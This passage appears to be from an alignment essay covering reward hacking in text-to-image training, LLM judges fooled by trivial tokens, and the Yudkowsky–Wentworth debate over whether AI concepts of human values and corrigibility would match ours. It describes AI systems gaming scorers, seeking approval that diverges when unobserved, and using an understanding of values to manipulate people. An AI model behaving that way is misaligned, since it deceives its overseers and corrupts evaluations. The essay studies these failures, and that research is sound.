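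The decline is easier to see in image generators. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), one generator's pictures began to deteriorate at around training step 160, with severely oversaturated colours, but its score kept rising. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found pictures with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a person's body merged with a bear's head. They then tested the scoring networks on pairs of pictures, one distorted and one not. A popular scorer trained on human preferences scored the undistorted picture higher only 53% of the time.

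Training with that scorer also raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. When Hong's team added a distortion detector, built from about 200 example pictures, realism rose to 0.58, although the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. People can evidently repair a learned concept once they notice how it fails. They noticed these failures because anyone can see that a person has too many arms, but a failure in a plan that nobody understands might go unnoticed.

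Reward models may also be worse at judging answers than the best concepts inside a large language model, which learns about good answers from far more than paired comparisons. But asking a language model to judge answers directly isn't clearly safer. Zhang and Huo's paper cites studies in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, was enough to get a high mark from such judges.

### Which concepts depend on the thinker?

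Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about whether an advanced system would have the right concepts. In a 2024 reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts about what one can do with things to match human ones less well than its concept of electrons would, but better than what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up.

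Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy to understand depends on who is reading it, unlike whether something is an apple. A system with nothing like mental effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky warns that people tend to overlook this dependence because they treat the boundary between easy and hard as a fact about the world.

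He counts both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) as heavily reflective. Another comment in the discussion suggests that values might be reflective because much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as pain and delight, or control over their own futures. A robot whose only goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world would not need these concepts.

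The line between reflective and other concepts isn't sharp. When one participant listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as examples of non-reflective concepts, another objected that people can disagree about whether a couple was ever married. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple was never married, while the objector would say they were. Someone else pointed out that two people also mean slightly different things by "be helpful", so people and machines may differ only in degree. A possible answer is that human brains share much the same design, which keeps the differences between people small.

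Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate, and gives Yudkowsky's view only a 10 to 20% chance. If Yudkowsky is right, he argues, most technical hopes for alignment fail together. People couldn't give a system their values. They also couldn't rely on it to follow instructions as intended, because it couldn't accurately represent what the instructions meant. Interpretability would yield only loose correlations. A system that cared about "humans" might replace people with something that took fewer resources and fitted its own version of the concept. Corrigibility would remain possible only if it were natural enough to translate anyway.

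Wentworth admits this is oversimplified. More realistically, a faithful translation would exist but be very long, so people would need great precision to install it.

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that a system has to model people's values to predict their behaviour. Values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does behaviour, and treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. The commenter who made this argument extended it to the values people would reach on reflection. To predict how a young cousin will behave as they grow up, it helps to have some idea of what they will care about as an adult. Another participant objected that what people say they value often differs from what they choose. The answer was that a good predictor would need to model both, since what people say about themselves also affects what they do.

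Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, described a system that could avoid human concepts entirely by simulating the world as quantum fields. Asked an exam question, it would simulate the person marking the exam and produce whatever answer earned the marks, without considering what the question meant. Another participant added that this works only while there is a real person to simulate. If people tell the system to do what they would approve of, and it then acts where nobody is watching, "approve" has to refer to something in its own model, and that thing may no longer resemble human approval.

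No real system has enough computing power for such a simulation, which is a good reason to expect shortcuts like "this person wants that". The reply about prediction therefore seems mostly right. A concept that depends on human make-up is no harder to learn for that reason alone, because to an outside observer human make-up is just another fact about the world. Today's language models already generate considerably detailed text about what people value.

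But a system trained by prediction is rewarded only for accuracy about what people actually say and do. This gives it little guidance about situations nobody has faced, and in some of these, as with carbon-14, people may have no settled view to learn. A further difficulty, the pointers problem, is that even familiar values concern things in people's own models of the world, not just their behaviour. So even if Yudkowsky is wrong about whether systems will have a concept of human values, he could be right that it would differ from ours where a powerful system would most depend on it.

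### Having a concept without pursuing it

A system could understand human values perfectly and use that understanding only to predict or manipulate people, much as a con artist understands what a victim wants without wanting the victim to have it. The commenter who argued that predictors would represent human values accepted this, and saw no reason to expect those values to become the system's own. The representation would still be useful as a starting point for people who had found another way to give a system a goal.

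Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth expects current training methods to reliably direct a system towards a goal its builders choose, even if the system contains a good enough version of the concept. Yudkowsky had guessed that they disagreed more about this, but Wentworth replied that they probably didn't. Wentworth is more hopeful about other methods, such as "Retargeting the Search", in which people would find the part of a system that searches for plans and give it a target expressed in the system's own concepts. That would require ontology identification to find the right concept, and then a way to connect it to the search.

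An intervention could help show whether a system pursues a concept. Researchers could change its representation of what people want, leave everything else alone, and see whether it chooses different plans or only makes different predictions about people. The test would need cases where what people want differs from what they would approve of after seeing the results. Otherwise, a system that only sought approval might pass.

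Using the concept to guide the search would also make its accuracy matter far more. When a system uses a concept only to predict people, an error in the concept causes an occasional wrong prediction, which further training can correct. But if the system uses the concept to score plans and searches for the highest score, it will favour plans that such errors make look better than they are.
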